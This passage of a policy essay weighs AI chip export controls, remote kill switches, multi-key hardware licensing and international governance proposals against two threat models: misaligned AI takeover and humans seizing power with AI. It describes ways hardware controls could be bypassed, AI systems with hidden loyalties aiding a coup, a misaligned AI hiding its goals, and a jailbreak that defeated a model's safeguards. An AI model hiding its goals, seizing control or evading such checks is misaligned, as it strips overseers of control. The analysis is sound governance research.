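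Both sides stood to gain from what they said. Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China, and the Chinese government wanted its companies to buy from Huawei. Independent proof would be hard to get. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during design and production. A buyer who takes a few chips apart and finds nothing still can't be sure about the rest.

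Reber cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The US National Security Agency developed this encryption device in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in that feature the following year, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes the Chip Security Act. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that location checks, unlike Clipper, give nobody access to a user's data. That is a fair defence of location checks, but it doesn't apply to a kill switch, which exists to give an outsider control. A hacker who took over a kill switch could shut down every service that depended on the chips.

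The Chip Security Act's clause against requiring kill switches hasn't ended the dispute, because the Senate's original bill also directed the Commerce and Defense Departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law sees this as a first step towards a kill switch. A study is not a mandate, but a foreign government deciding which chips to buy has to consider what American law might require in several years.

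### Fear of being cut off

If a buyer puts the chance of a cut-off at 2% a year, the chance over a chip's five-year life is about 10%. For an ordinary company, this risk matters less than performance. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 give the average Nvidia chip more than six times the computing power of the average Huawei chip. A defence ministry would give the risk more weight, because a cut-off would probably come during a crisis, when the ministry needed the chips most.

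Fear of a kill switch may not fully explain China's choices. Lohn raises it as a possible motive, but also points to a policy of promoting Chinese chips even if that causes shortages. That policy would make sense without a kill switch, since the United States has already shown that it will stop deliveries. But a working remote lock would strengthen the case for it and give friendly countries a reason to follow.

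### Dividing the key

Buyers would have less to fear if no single government held the key. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out the most developed proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, written for ARIA, a British government research agency. A separate processor beside the AI chip, in a tamper-resistant case, would check that the chip's work follows a set of rules. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the processor would accept new rules only if enough of the parties named in advance had approved them.

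Suppose the United States, China and the European Union each hold a key, and a chip needs two signatures to renew its licence. If the United States refuses to renew the licences of chips in Chinese data centers, China and the EU can sign instead, and the chips keep running. Someone who steals the American key can't issue licences without a second key.

The number of signatures needed determines which danger is greater. The table assumes that thieves have a 10% chance of obtaining each key, that each keyholder has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing to sign, and that these events are all independent.

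| Signatures needed to renew | Chance that thieves can issue licences | Chance that wrongful refusals stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 27% |

A two-of-three rule looks like a good compromise only if the keyholders act independently. If the United States and the EU both refused, they could stop every licensed chip in China, and the threat alone might win them concessions. Aarne and Petrie warn that two blocs could use the system this way to make demands of the third. They also expect major states to insist on a veto over new rules, because a majority could otherwise pass a rule that slowed down the chips or models one country relied on.

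A veto can cause deadlock. Under Aarne and Petrie's basic plan, all the approvers must sign any change to the rules, and each set of rules expires after a period such as three months. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones, so that a disagreement doesn't shut down the world's AI chips. But a state that secretly found a way around the rules could veto the repair and become the only state free to ignore them. With two-of-three approval, the other states could make the repair without its consent.

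If one signature could extend the old rules, a state could also publicly approve stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for chips it claimed to have lost in transit. Requiring two signatures would mean it needed an accomplice.

Keyholders also have to avoid losing their keys. If an attacker permanently destroyed two of the three keys, no chip could renew its licence again. Backups in several places would reduce that risk, but each copy would add to the risk of theft. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would unlock only some of them.

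The chipmaker may be able to get around all three keyholders. In Petrie's 2024 design, the public keys used to check licences are part of the firmware, which the chipmaker signs. A thief, a dishonest employee or a government able to give Nvidia orders could use Nvidia's signing key to install firmware with different keys or no lock. FlexHEGs address this by requiring the approvers' consent for firmware updates too. Petrie's later design builds the public keys permanently into the circuits.

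The remaining risk is that someone could alter the circuits at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors from each bloc watch production and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices, and would almost certainly catch at least one of 10,000. The check works well against a state that wants a large secret cluster, but badly against one that wants to steal a model, because a single altered device might be enough.

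If the blocs don't trust one another's factories, each could build its own version of the checking processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc could then use a hidden flaw in its own processor to break the rules unnoticed. But either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor disagree on purpose.

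## Why one threat model favours the controls and another opposes them

People who expect misaligned AI to take control usually want fewer developers and some way to stop them all, while those who expect a president or chief executive to seize power with AI usually want more developers and nobody able to stop them all. The two groups can agree on how export controls and off-switches work and still disagree about whether to have them, because they differ over which disaster is more likely and which would be worse.

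### A rule for comparing the dangers

Restricting chips does more good than harm if it prevents more harm from takeover and war than it adds by concentrating power. Each harm is a probability multiplied by a severity. Let *t* and *w* be the amounts by which a restriction lowers the risks of AI takeover and war, and *p* the amount by which it raises the risk that a few people seize power. If *A*, *B* and *C* measure how bad those three outcomes would be, the restriction is worthwhile when

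*tA* + *wB* > *pC*.

The table omits war and treats the other two outcomes as equally bad. Its numbers are illustrative, and adding the risks assumes that the two disasters cannot both happen.

| Main danger | Takeover risk, without and with the restriction | Seizure risk, without and with it | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 20% → 10% | 2% → 5% | 22% → 15% |
| Seizure of power by people | 5% → 3% | 5% → 15% | 10% → 18% |

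Someone who accepts the estimates in the first row should support the restriction, while someone who accepts those in the second should oppose it. In the first row, the restriction lowers takeover risk by 10 points and raises seizure risk by 3 points, so opposing it would make sense only if a seizure of power were more than 3.3 times as bad as a takeover. In the second row, supporting it would make sense only if a takeover were more than five times as bad as a seizure.

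Controls might provoke a war or prevent one, so the risk of war can count for or against them. If the restriction in the first row raised that risk by 4 points, and a war were half as bad as a takeover, this would cancel 2 of the 10 points gained, and the restriction would still be worthwhile.

### Whether a human or an AI in power would be worse

How bad a takeover would be depends partly on what the new ruler would do. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the study of AI-enabled coups, leans towards thinking that a human ruler would be worse than an AI.

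Davidson starts by comparing typical humans with typical AI systems. Evolution favoured selfishness whenever people could get away with it, and people often still benefit from it. Developers can watch a model throughout its training and try to reward only good behaviour. Davidson finds current models more patient, honest and selfless than people.

Typical humans don't seize power, and an AI that did so would be one whose training had gone wrong. The difference between typical members of a group and those who seize power matters more for AI, because nobody knows much about what future systems will want. Suppose a score measures how good a human's or an AI's aims are for humanity. Humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 2. If every human and AI that scores below −1 seizes power, about 16% of each group does so. Those humans average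 about −1.5 and those AI systems about −2, so the AI systems that seize power have worse aims than the humans who do, even though AI systems have better aims on average.

Davidson draws a similar graph, then argues that it overstates the danger from AI. Whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects rules and human control, and only partly on whether its long-term aims are good. Its developers might fail to make it respect rules and human control, but largely succeed in giving it good aims. If the two traits were unrelated, AI systems that seized power would still average 1, and humans who did so would average 0.

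Davidson expects the humans who seize power to be unusually self-obsessed, and thinks people are more likely than AI to act out of sadism or revenge. A secure ruler with enormous wealth would have fewer reasons to hurt anyone, which might reduce that danger. Davidson also expects a very capable AI to avoid some disastrous mistakes that a human might make, although the human could ask AI for advice.

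His argument is weakest where it extends from today's models to future ones. He notes that developers may do most of their training in automated environments that reward finishing tasks, and much less of it in ones that reward kindness. An AI trained that way could use large parts of the future for things of no value to people. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several researchers had considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation.

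An AI takeover could also kill many of the people alive today, while a human dictator would presumably want people alive to rule over. So someone who cares most about people living now has reason to consider an AI takeover worse, even if Davidson is right about the far future. He doesn't quantify how much worse one outcome is than the other, but a slight preference either way wouldn't change the conclusion in either row of the table.

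### Who the controls exclude

Some people who fear tyranny support chip controls because the tyrant they fear is a foreign government. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the possible tyrants, putting the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centers, and finally AI companies, which he admits is awkward to say as the head of one. He calls refusing to sell chips and chipmaking tools to China perhaps the most important single step anyone can take. He argues that China is several years from making frontier chips in quantity and that the decisive AI will probably arrive before then.

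A year earlier, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that if China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have extremely powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, and China might pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China couldn't get them, he wrote, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time.

Neither world has fully come about. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use millions of H100-equivalents, but many developers share them. Amodei also thought it would be hard to hide even $10 billion of smuggling. He valued 50,000 older Nvidia chips at about $1 billion. At that price, the chips in Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling through 2025 would be worth about $13 billion.

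Amodei's company, Anthropic, blames weak enforcement. Its paper *2028* (2026) argues that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the loopholes and stopped distillation. The paper cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Under the earlier formula for converting chips into months, an 11-fold advantage gives a lead of about 11 months at the older pace of progress and 5 at the doubled pace. Even the low end of Anthropic's range would therefore also require American companies to keep their methods secret.

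Anthropic also argues that the excluded developers are less careful. A US government centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is stronger evidence about misuse than about takeover, which could begin inside a developer that tests its models well.

Amodei's strongest argument is that a balance of power between states doesn't protect the people inside them. If several governments had equally good AI, each could still use it to repress citizens who had none. Selling chips to China would spread AI among governments without necessarily spreading it among people. But withholding chips may not free anyone in China either, since the government already runs AI surveillance with the chips it has.

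The same argument applies to the leading country. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that democracies share chips within a coalition and deny them to adversaries. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A lead that large would protect the coalition, but every country outside it would have to trust the coalition not to use that lead against them. Amodei concedes that democracies might turn AI on their own people, and writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of it.

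The next table separates a seizure of power at home from domination by an authoritarian rival. Again, the numbers are illustrative, and all the outcomes are assumed to be equally bad.

| Restriction | Takeover | Seizure at home | Domination by a rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2% | 6% | 28% |
| No chips for the rival | 15% | 5% | 2% | 22% |
| The same, plus licences for friendly countries | 15% | 7% | 2% | 24% |
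| No chips for the rival, plus a single national project | 12% | 15% | 2% | 29% |

Whether someone supports "the controls" can depend on which control you ask about. Someone who cared only about tyranny would support the plain export ban here, because it cuts the combined risk of the two kinds of tyranny from 8% to 7%. They would reject licences for friendly countries, which the November 2026 rule introduced in five of them, and would strongly reject a single national project.

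### What fast progress changes

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, said in Toronto in November 2026 that the risk of AI takeover within three years was high, and "something like a coin flip" if development went as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that even the US president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military.

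Christiano, who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave shorter-term figures in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, putting the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three and the chance of takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If every takeover required superintelligence, these figures would imply about a 30% chance of takeover within the year, given that superintelligence arrived in that time.

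A 50% risk over three years equals about 21% a year. If slowing down cut the yearly risk to 10%, the three-year risk would fall by 23 points to 27%, more than twice the benefit in the first row of the first table. These are the judgments of one person, though a well-informed one, and Christiano thinks the risk would remain very high even if governments slowed development.

His argument doesn't directly support chip controls, however, because the labs closest to superintelligence are American, and export rules don't limit how many chips they can buy. He wants the labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence partway through its development, and the labs could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their models going wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast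 With Paul Christiano*, describes a similar condition, in which both alignment and security must be ready before work resumes.

Chip controls on China would reduce this danger mainly by giving American labs time, so the benefit depends on how the labs use it. In the first row of the first table, suppose takeover risk falls by 10 points only if the labs spend their lead on safety, while the controls add 3 points of seizure risk either way. The controls are then worthwhile only if the chance that the labs spend their lead on safety is above 30%.

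Amodei counts on that chance. He wrote in January 2026 that holding back autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully, with a common legal framework to manage the race between their own companies. At the time, he called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". By September, faster progress had persuaded him that the industry had to slow down, and in November he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Such a law would make the buffer he wants more useful. Without one, American developers' behaviour gives little reason to assume the chance is above 30%.

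Fast progress makes both disasters more likely. It leaves less time to notice that a model is misaligned, and it makes a lead of a few months more useful to someone planning a coup. If it doubled every number in the first table, the stakes would double but the verdicts would stay the same. It changes a verdict only if it affects one danger more than the other. For example, if fast progress put the leader's AI so far ahead that the controls in the first row raised seizure risk from 2% to 14%, they would do more harm than good, even though they still cut takeover risk by 10 points.

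A person worried only about AI takeover could also oppose a single project, because having no outsiders able to inspect its models would help a misaligned AI hide its goals as much as it would help a human plotter. Hadshar notes that some conditions that would let misaligned AI seize power would also help the people who control it. 80,000 Hours, which published her profile, ranks AI takeover as its top problem but also lists concentrated power among the most pressing.

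### Alternatives to keeping AI scarce

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to putting any single group in charge. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he argued for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without a central authority, such as secure software and better protection against airborne disease. If defence is strong enough, many people can have powerful AI without any of them being able to ruin or control the others.

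Biology is the hard case for this approach. Amodei shares Pilz and colleagues' worry that attack is easier than defence there, though he thinks defence has a better chance in cybersecurity. He also argues that only comparably powerful AI could counter an autocracy's drones or hackers. Buterin could use the same argument, since citizens would need comparable AI to resist their own government.

Buterin doesn't reject every control on hardware. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested, as a last resort, a way to cut the world's available compute by 90% or more for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies, which would have to approve all of the chips or none. That design would remove the power that makes an American off-switch so threatening, the power to switch off one country's chips and spare another's. It would still leave the three bodies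 with great power over everyone.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether keeping AI scarce can work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they contrast nonproliferation, which limits who can get powerful AI, with resilience, which limits the damage when something goes wrong. Because the knowledge needed to build AI is widespread and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling, nonproliferation would require ever stricter enforcement. It would also leave society relying on a few models, and a flaw in one could affect everyone who used it. They prefer better defences, more openness and stronger institutions, which help regardless of who the attacker is.

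The case for resilience instead of chip controls depends on AI spreading through the economy slowly, over decades, because organisations take time to change. The advances of 2026 don't refute this, since a model can improve much faster than a hospital or an army learns to use it. But cyberattacks can harm organisations that haven't adopted AI, and automated AI research can begin inside a single company. Resilience is also compatible with chip controls, since a lead gives defenders time and better defences make it matter less whether the lead lasts.

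Nvidia objects that the United States loses by not selling chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Brussels Report. The wider argument is that sales keep other countries dependent on American technology. Amodei replies that this is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

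That reply assumes the chips are as dangerous as weapons, which is what the two men disagree about. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Huang also dissented when other chief executives supported a slowdown in September. Nvidia's argument also has a more practical problem. China had already told publicly owned computing centres to buy more than half their chips from domestic suppliers, so ending the American controls wouldn't restore the old market share. Sales would give Chinese developers more compute immediately, but their dependence on American technology might not last.

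The table sets out what each of these people or companies fears and the belief on which their position most depends.

| Who | Main fear | Preferred response | Belief it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI-backed dictatorship, above all in China | Deny China chips and regulate developers at home | Democracies will use their lead carefully |
| Christiano | Misaligned AI takes control | Pause at the leading labs until they are secure | Superintelligence could arrive very soon |
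| Davidson | A few people use AI to seize power | Several projects that can check one another | AI could replace a plotter's human supporters |
| Buterin | Any one group in control | Defensive technology, with a pause for everyone as a last resort | Defence can keep up with attack |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Misuse, accidents and fragile institutions | Resilience | AI will spread slowly enough for society to adapt |
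| Nvidia | American technology loses its markets | Sell chips widely | Buyers will stay dependent |

### Disagreements about facts

Evidence could settle several of these disputes without anyone changing their values. One is whether the American government's checks would survive. In the AXRP interview, Davidson cited Hungary as a recent example of a democracy that gradually lost such checks. Parekh reports that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Someone who trusts the courts and Congress to limit such powers can accept a large American lead more easily than someone who doesn't.

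There is also disagreement about how China would respond to falling behind. Anthropic thinks talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should use the threat of restrictions to win limits that bind both countries. If Salib is right, a restriction is most valuable when the US government is willing to lift it. The Chinese government's reaction to an actual offer would be better evidence than either argument.

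How well the controls work also matters. If they hold Chinese developers back only slightly, they do little to prevent a takeover and little to help an American plotter. The lost sales, China's retaliation and the strain on allies could then outweigh both effects. Evidence that the controls are weak therefore suggests that the government should either enforce them properly or give them up, but it doesn't support Davidson over Amodei.

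### Disagreements about values

Two people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about the controls. One might care mainly about preventing deaths in the next few decades and see tyranny as something people could eventually overthrow. The other might think a permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction, because either would end humanity's chance to decide its own future. Using the figures in the first table, the first person would support the restriction in the second row only if they rated a takeover more than five times as bad as a seizure of power. That rating isn't extreme if a takeover would kill most people and a dictatorship might end.

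People also differ over whose freedom counts. An American might see an American lead in AI as protection, while a Brazilian might see it as one foreign power replacing another. The Brazilian could agree with Amodei on the facts about China and still object that Brazilians can't vote for the government that controls the chips.

Some people would accept a long delay to avoid concentrated power. Buterin ran Twitter polls asking people to choose between advanced AI under one group's monopoly and a ten-year delay. The polls covered nine possible monopolists, including companies, governments and international bodies, and a majority preferred the delay every time. However, the choice was hypothetical, and his followers don't represent the public.

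## Ways to keep developers few without leaving one party in charge

Buterin's polls offered a choice between a monopoly and a ten-year delay. Several people have looked for an option in between, where only a few developers work at the frontier and someone outside can stop them.

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines merging companies, the simplest way to end a race between them. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do essentially any economically useful task as well as people can. A merged project would have no Western competitors, though teams inside it might still compete. Forethought thinks the benefit of ending the race could be modest, because regulation can also restrain separate projects, and competitors sometimes make each other safer by testing each other's models or publishing safety research.

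Merging would also pool chips, which could lengthen the American lead over China. At the end of 2025, the five American developers that Epoch AI studied were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. By the earlier formula for converting chips into months of lead, devoting all of them to one model would add about five and a half months at the older pace of progress and just under three at the doubled pace. But Forethought expects China to respond by speeding up, perhaps by merging its own developers. If China's largest project also grew 3.5-fold, the gain would disappear. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically hard to pause, even with a longer lead.

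A single project would have fewer systems to defend against theft and more government help defending them. It would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it sooner. Forethought therefore thinks merging projects would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China.

The main drawback of merging Western projects into one is that no Western competitor would have the skill and motive to expose misconduct. A single project would also work much more closely with the White House than five projects that have to share a president's attention. Designers could try to limit these problems by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by barring the project from political lobbying. Forethought replies that a government could drop such rules later, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good models to survive. It calls the question very unclear but guesses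 that merging would do more harm than good. The outside checks do seem more valuable than a few extra months of lead, which China might cancel out.

### Four ways to divide control

Other proposals would divide control over frontier AI among several parties. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes a joint project modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation that built a global satellite network in the 1960s. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would open AGI companies to investors worldwide. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) would give countries access to chips and AI in return for adopting safety rules. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would instead stop frontier development altogether.

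| Design | Who would control the chips | Who could use the AI | Who could veto | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project | The project, with half its data centers in the US | Members, and other countries that agree not to train frontier models | The US on everything; any four of the nine founders on major decisions | The US seizes the project |
| Open shareholding | One or several companies | Whoever the companies sell to, within the host government's rules | The host government and the main voting shareholders | The host government takes over the company |
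| Access in return for safety | Companies in countries that follow the rules | Members, with help for poorer ones | Nobody over a single training run | China makes enough chips of its own |
| Halt | Their owners, at sites that inspectors monitor | Everyone, but only existing models and new ones within the limits | The US and China, each alone | A secret project, or one side quits |

### Joint ownership

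The founders of MacAskill's project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the largest training runs outside the project unless the project approved them. The United States would have 52% of the shares and the other eight founders a combined 15%. A simple majority would settle most matters. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

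The two-thirds rule may not be a strong check on a country with 52% of the shares. Companies and non-founding countries could buy 23% of the shares, and those owned by companies would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the rule counted only voting shares, the United States would have at least 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds alone. The real check would then be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree.

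MacAskill also proposes safeguards in case the American government ignores the votes. Half the data centers would be abroad, leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model weights. Decrypting the weights would require two-thirds of the founding countries. But a model has to be decrypted to run, so a government that seized a working data center might still get a usable copy.

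MacAskill wants the project to attempt training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies otherwise would, so that it gets far ahead of everyone else. He accepts that AGI would arrive sooner, because he thinks being able to pause matters more. But such a large lead would also make the project more worth seizing. MacAskill only tentatively favours the project, and worries that well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less than it would.

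Bostrom's design requires fewer changes. He describes it as "basically the status quo", since foreigners can already buy shares in several AI companies. He would add stronger promises that the host government won't nationalise the companies, and might cap any one country's holding at about 20%. A foreign official or business leader with shares in an American company would have a reason to want it to succeed and less reason to race against it. Bostrom expects this to weaken China's motive for a separate project only slightly.

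Wide ownership doesn't guarantee wide control. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others 1,000. If founders held 1% of the shares, at 1,000 votes per share, and the public held the rest, at one vote per share, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like votes as well as profits to be widely spread, but a company's existing owners might not.

The host government would keep its power to block a model or stop development. Bostrom recognises that a company with enormous profits and few employees would be a tempting target for nationalisation, but he hopes its many shareholders would defend it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that a government can seriously damage a company without taking it over.

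Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. He suggests that if there were one, governments could help it by restricting its competitors' access to chips and waiving antitrust law. Such rules would apply the logic of export controls to domestic companies, and the number of American developers would fall along with the number of AI states.

### Access in return for safety

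Under US rules, a country's access to chips depends largely on which list it is on and what officials in Washington decide. O'Keefe proposes an international agreement that would make access depend on how a country behaves. Each member would regulate its frontier developers to a common safety standard, share the benefits of AI with poorer members, and help keep chips from non-members. Inspectors and other members would check compliance, and a member that broke the rules could lose access to new hardware and software.

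This would leave several developers, spread across several countries. Its main weakness is that expulsion works slowly, because chips already delivered keep running. If the world's stock of compute tripled every year, a country that received no new chips would still have a third of its former share after one year and a ninth after two. A takeover or a coup could happen before the penalty had much effect.

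O'Keefe also doubts that governments would regulate their own military projects as strictly as they regulate private companies. Generous benefit-sharing creates another problem, since a country could accept chips and then keep them after leaving the agreement. He wants procedures that restrain the more powerful members, but the states that make the chips would still be the hardest to punish.

### A halt with monitored chips

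MIRI's draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the number used to train GPT-4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in a monitored data center.

The limit of 16 chips makes sense given the other two numbers. Under Sastry and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s would take about 24 days to perform 10^22 operations and 6.7 years to perform 10^24. But MIRI estimates that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After two years of this, 16 chips could match the capability of today's 10^24-operation run in about nine months. The draft therefore also restricts research into better ways of building frontier models, which would require governments to track thousands of researchers.

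The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each has a veto. Other countries would have no vote unless both invited them to join. The agreement's director-general could tighten the limits in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless both governments agreed to extend the change. A government that had found a loophole could therefore reopen it after 30 days by refusing an extension.

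MIRI accepts that a government could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but argues that the present race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a fair reply if the halt holds. But the chips would still exist, so a country that quit could quickly make up the lost training. If the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 worked as one cluster, they could complete a run 50 times the size of GPT-4's in about three weeks. Chinese negotiators would surely notice that the United States, with roughly seven times as much compute as China, would gain more by quitting.

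### What happened to Intelsat and the nuclear inspectors

Intelsat began under interim terms in 1964 that gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat's rules gave allies limited influence. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. For some of them, including budgets and launches, the additional share fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so with their support the United States could then pass these decisions even if all the European members opposed them.

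The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite network alone, but it wanted partners because it hoped to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and because the alternative was a private monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. European governments couldn't build a competing system, so they accepted the initial terms in return for a promise to renegotiate them. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from the American company that had run the system.

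Everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which made the promise easier to keep, but a lead in AI might grow. MacAskill's draft treaty also starts with interim terms, and calls for permanent ones within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The allies could therefore be renegotiating just when the United States needed them least. They have one advantage they lacked in 1964, which is that the United States now depends on Dutch and Taiwanese companies for its chips. That would matter less once the United States had enough chips.

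Intelsat lost its purpose when the Cold War ended and cables offered a cheaper way to carry calls. Its members privatised it in 2001, which did little harm because customers could go elsewhere. But if the leading country lost interest in a project that held the only superintelligence, the other members might have no alternative.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides power more evenly. Each of the 35 countries on its board has one vote, although punishing a violator can depend on the UN Security Council, where five countries have vetoes. IAEA inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The related Non-Proliferation Treaty offered members help with peaceful nuclear technology, and 191 states joined. O'Keefe notes that some people in poorer countries think the help fell short. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and North Korea left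 it and built a bomb.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States withdrew in 2018 anyway. Inspections of AI data centers could likewise give each side good information and still not stop a powerful state from leaving the agreement. The inspection methods could also take a long time to develop. O'Keefe points out that the methods for nuclear inspections took decades.

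### Checks inside the leading country

None of these international designs would reliably stop an American president or chief executive from turning AI against American institutions. In their study of AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend domestic checks, in which developers would give capable models to the executive branch and also to Congress, the courts and outside watchdogs. Those other bodies would need chips to make much use of the models, so the law could reserve some for them. One percent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 was about 17,400 H100-equivalents. If each H100 could do the work of five people, as in the earlier estimate, that share would equal a staff of 87,000.

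The study also calls for rules that forbid AI to help anyone seize power, whoever gives the order. Developers would build these rules into their models, and governments would write them into law and procurement contracts. The Pentagon dispute showed a weakness of relying on contracts alone, because Anthropic couldn't see whether officials were following its terms. Rules inside a model are harder for a customer to break, but the people who train the model can remove them.

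Outside auditors could check a model for hidden loyalties by examining its training data, its behaviour and the records of who changed it. If each audit had a 30% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, five independent audits would have an 83% chance of finding it, but five auditors who used the same method might do little better than one.

Armed forces could also buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single company's model ran everything. But Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed if a tenth of military AI systems had hidden loyalties and the rest did nothing. If that is right, buying equally from four suppliers would not be enough, because each would provide a quarter of the systems. The other systems would have to resist, and somebody would have to decide in advance when they should.

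The United States could adopt all these checks while keeping its export controls. That would be difficult because Congress would have to impose them on a president who might not want them, and do so before anyone had tried to misuse the AI.

### Whether governments would agree

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI risk, but accepted no limits on chips or training. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also planned a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Xi publicly called for AI to remain "under human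 control", while Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Neither government has to give up any chips to keep the promise, and each would struggle to check whether the other was keeping it.

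That same week, the United States tightened its rules on rented chips. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. MIRI's halt would require the United States to give up that lead, and the draft conceded in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree. It suggests starting with measures that build trust, and the incident channel is a small one.

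China's government has been more willing to propose new institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank that takes a hard line on China. NIPP (2026) argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, while the rule of law would hold the United States to its promises. MIRI's draft relies heavily on inspections because it assumes that neither side trusts the other. But suspicion like NIPP's could still block an agreement, because two-thirds of the Senate must approve a formal US treaty.

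Chips may also be a weaker incentive for China than O'Keefe's plan requires. Bessent linked China's few H200 orders to its effort to build its own chip industry. If Beijing would rather do without American chips than depend on them, it has less to gain from joining and less to lose if expelled. The offer might appeal more to Malaysia or Brazil. Both now need American licences for most large purchases and would gain from a written rule that officials in Washington couldn't easily change.

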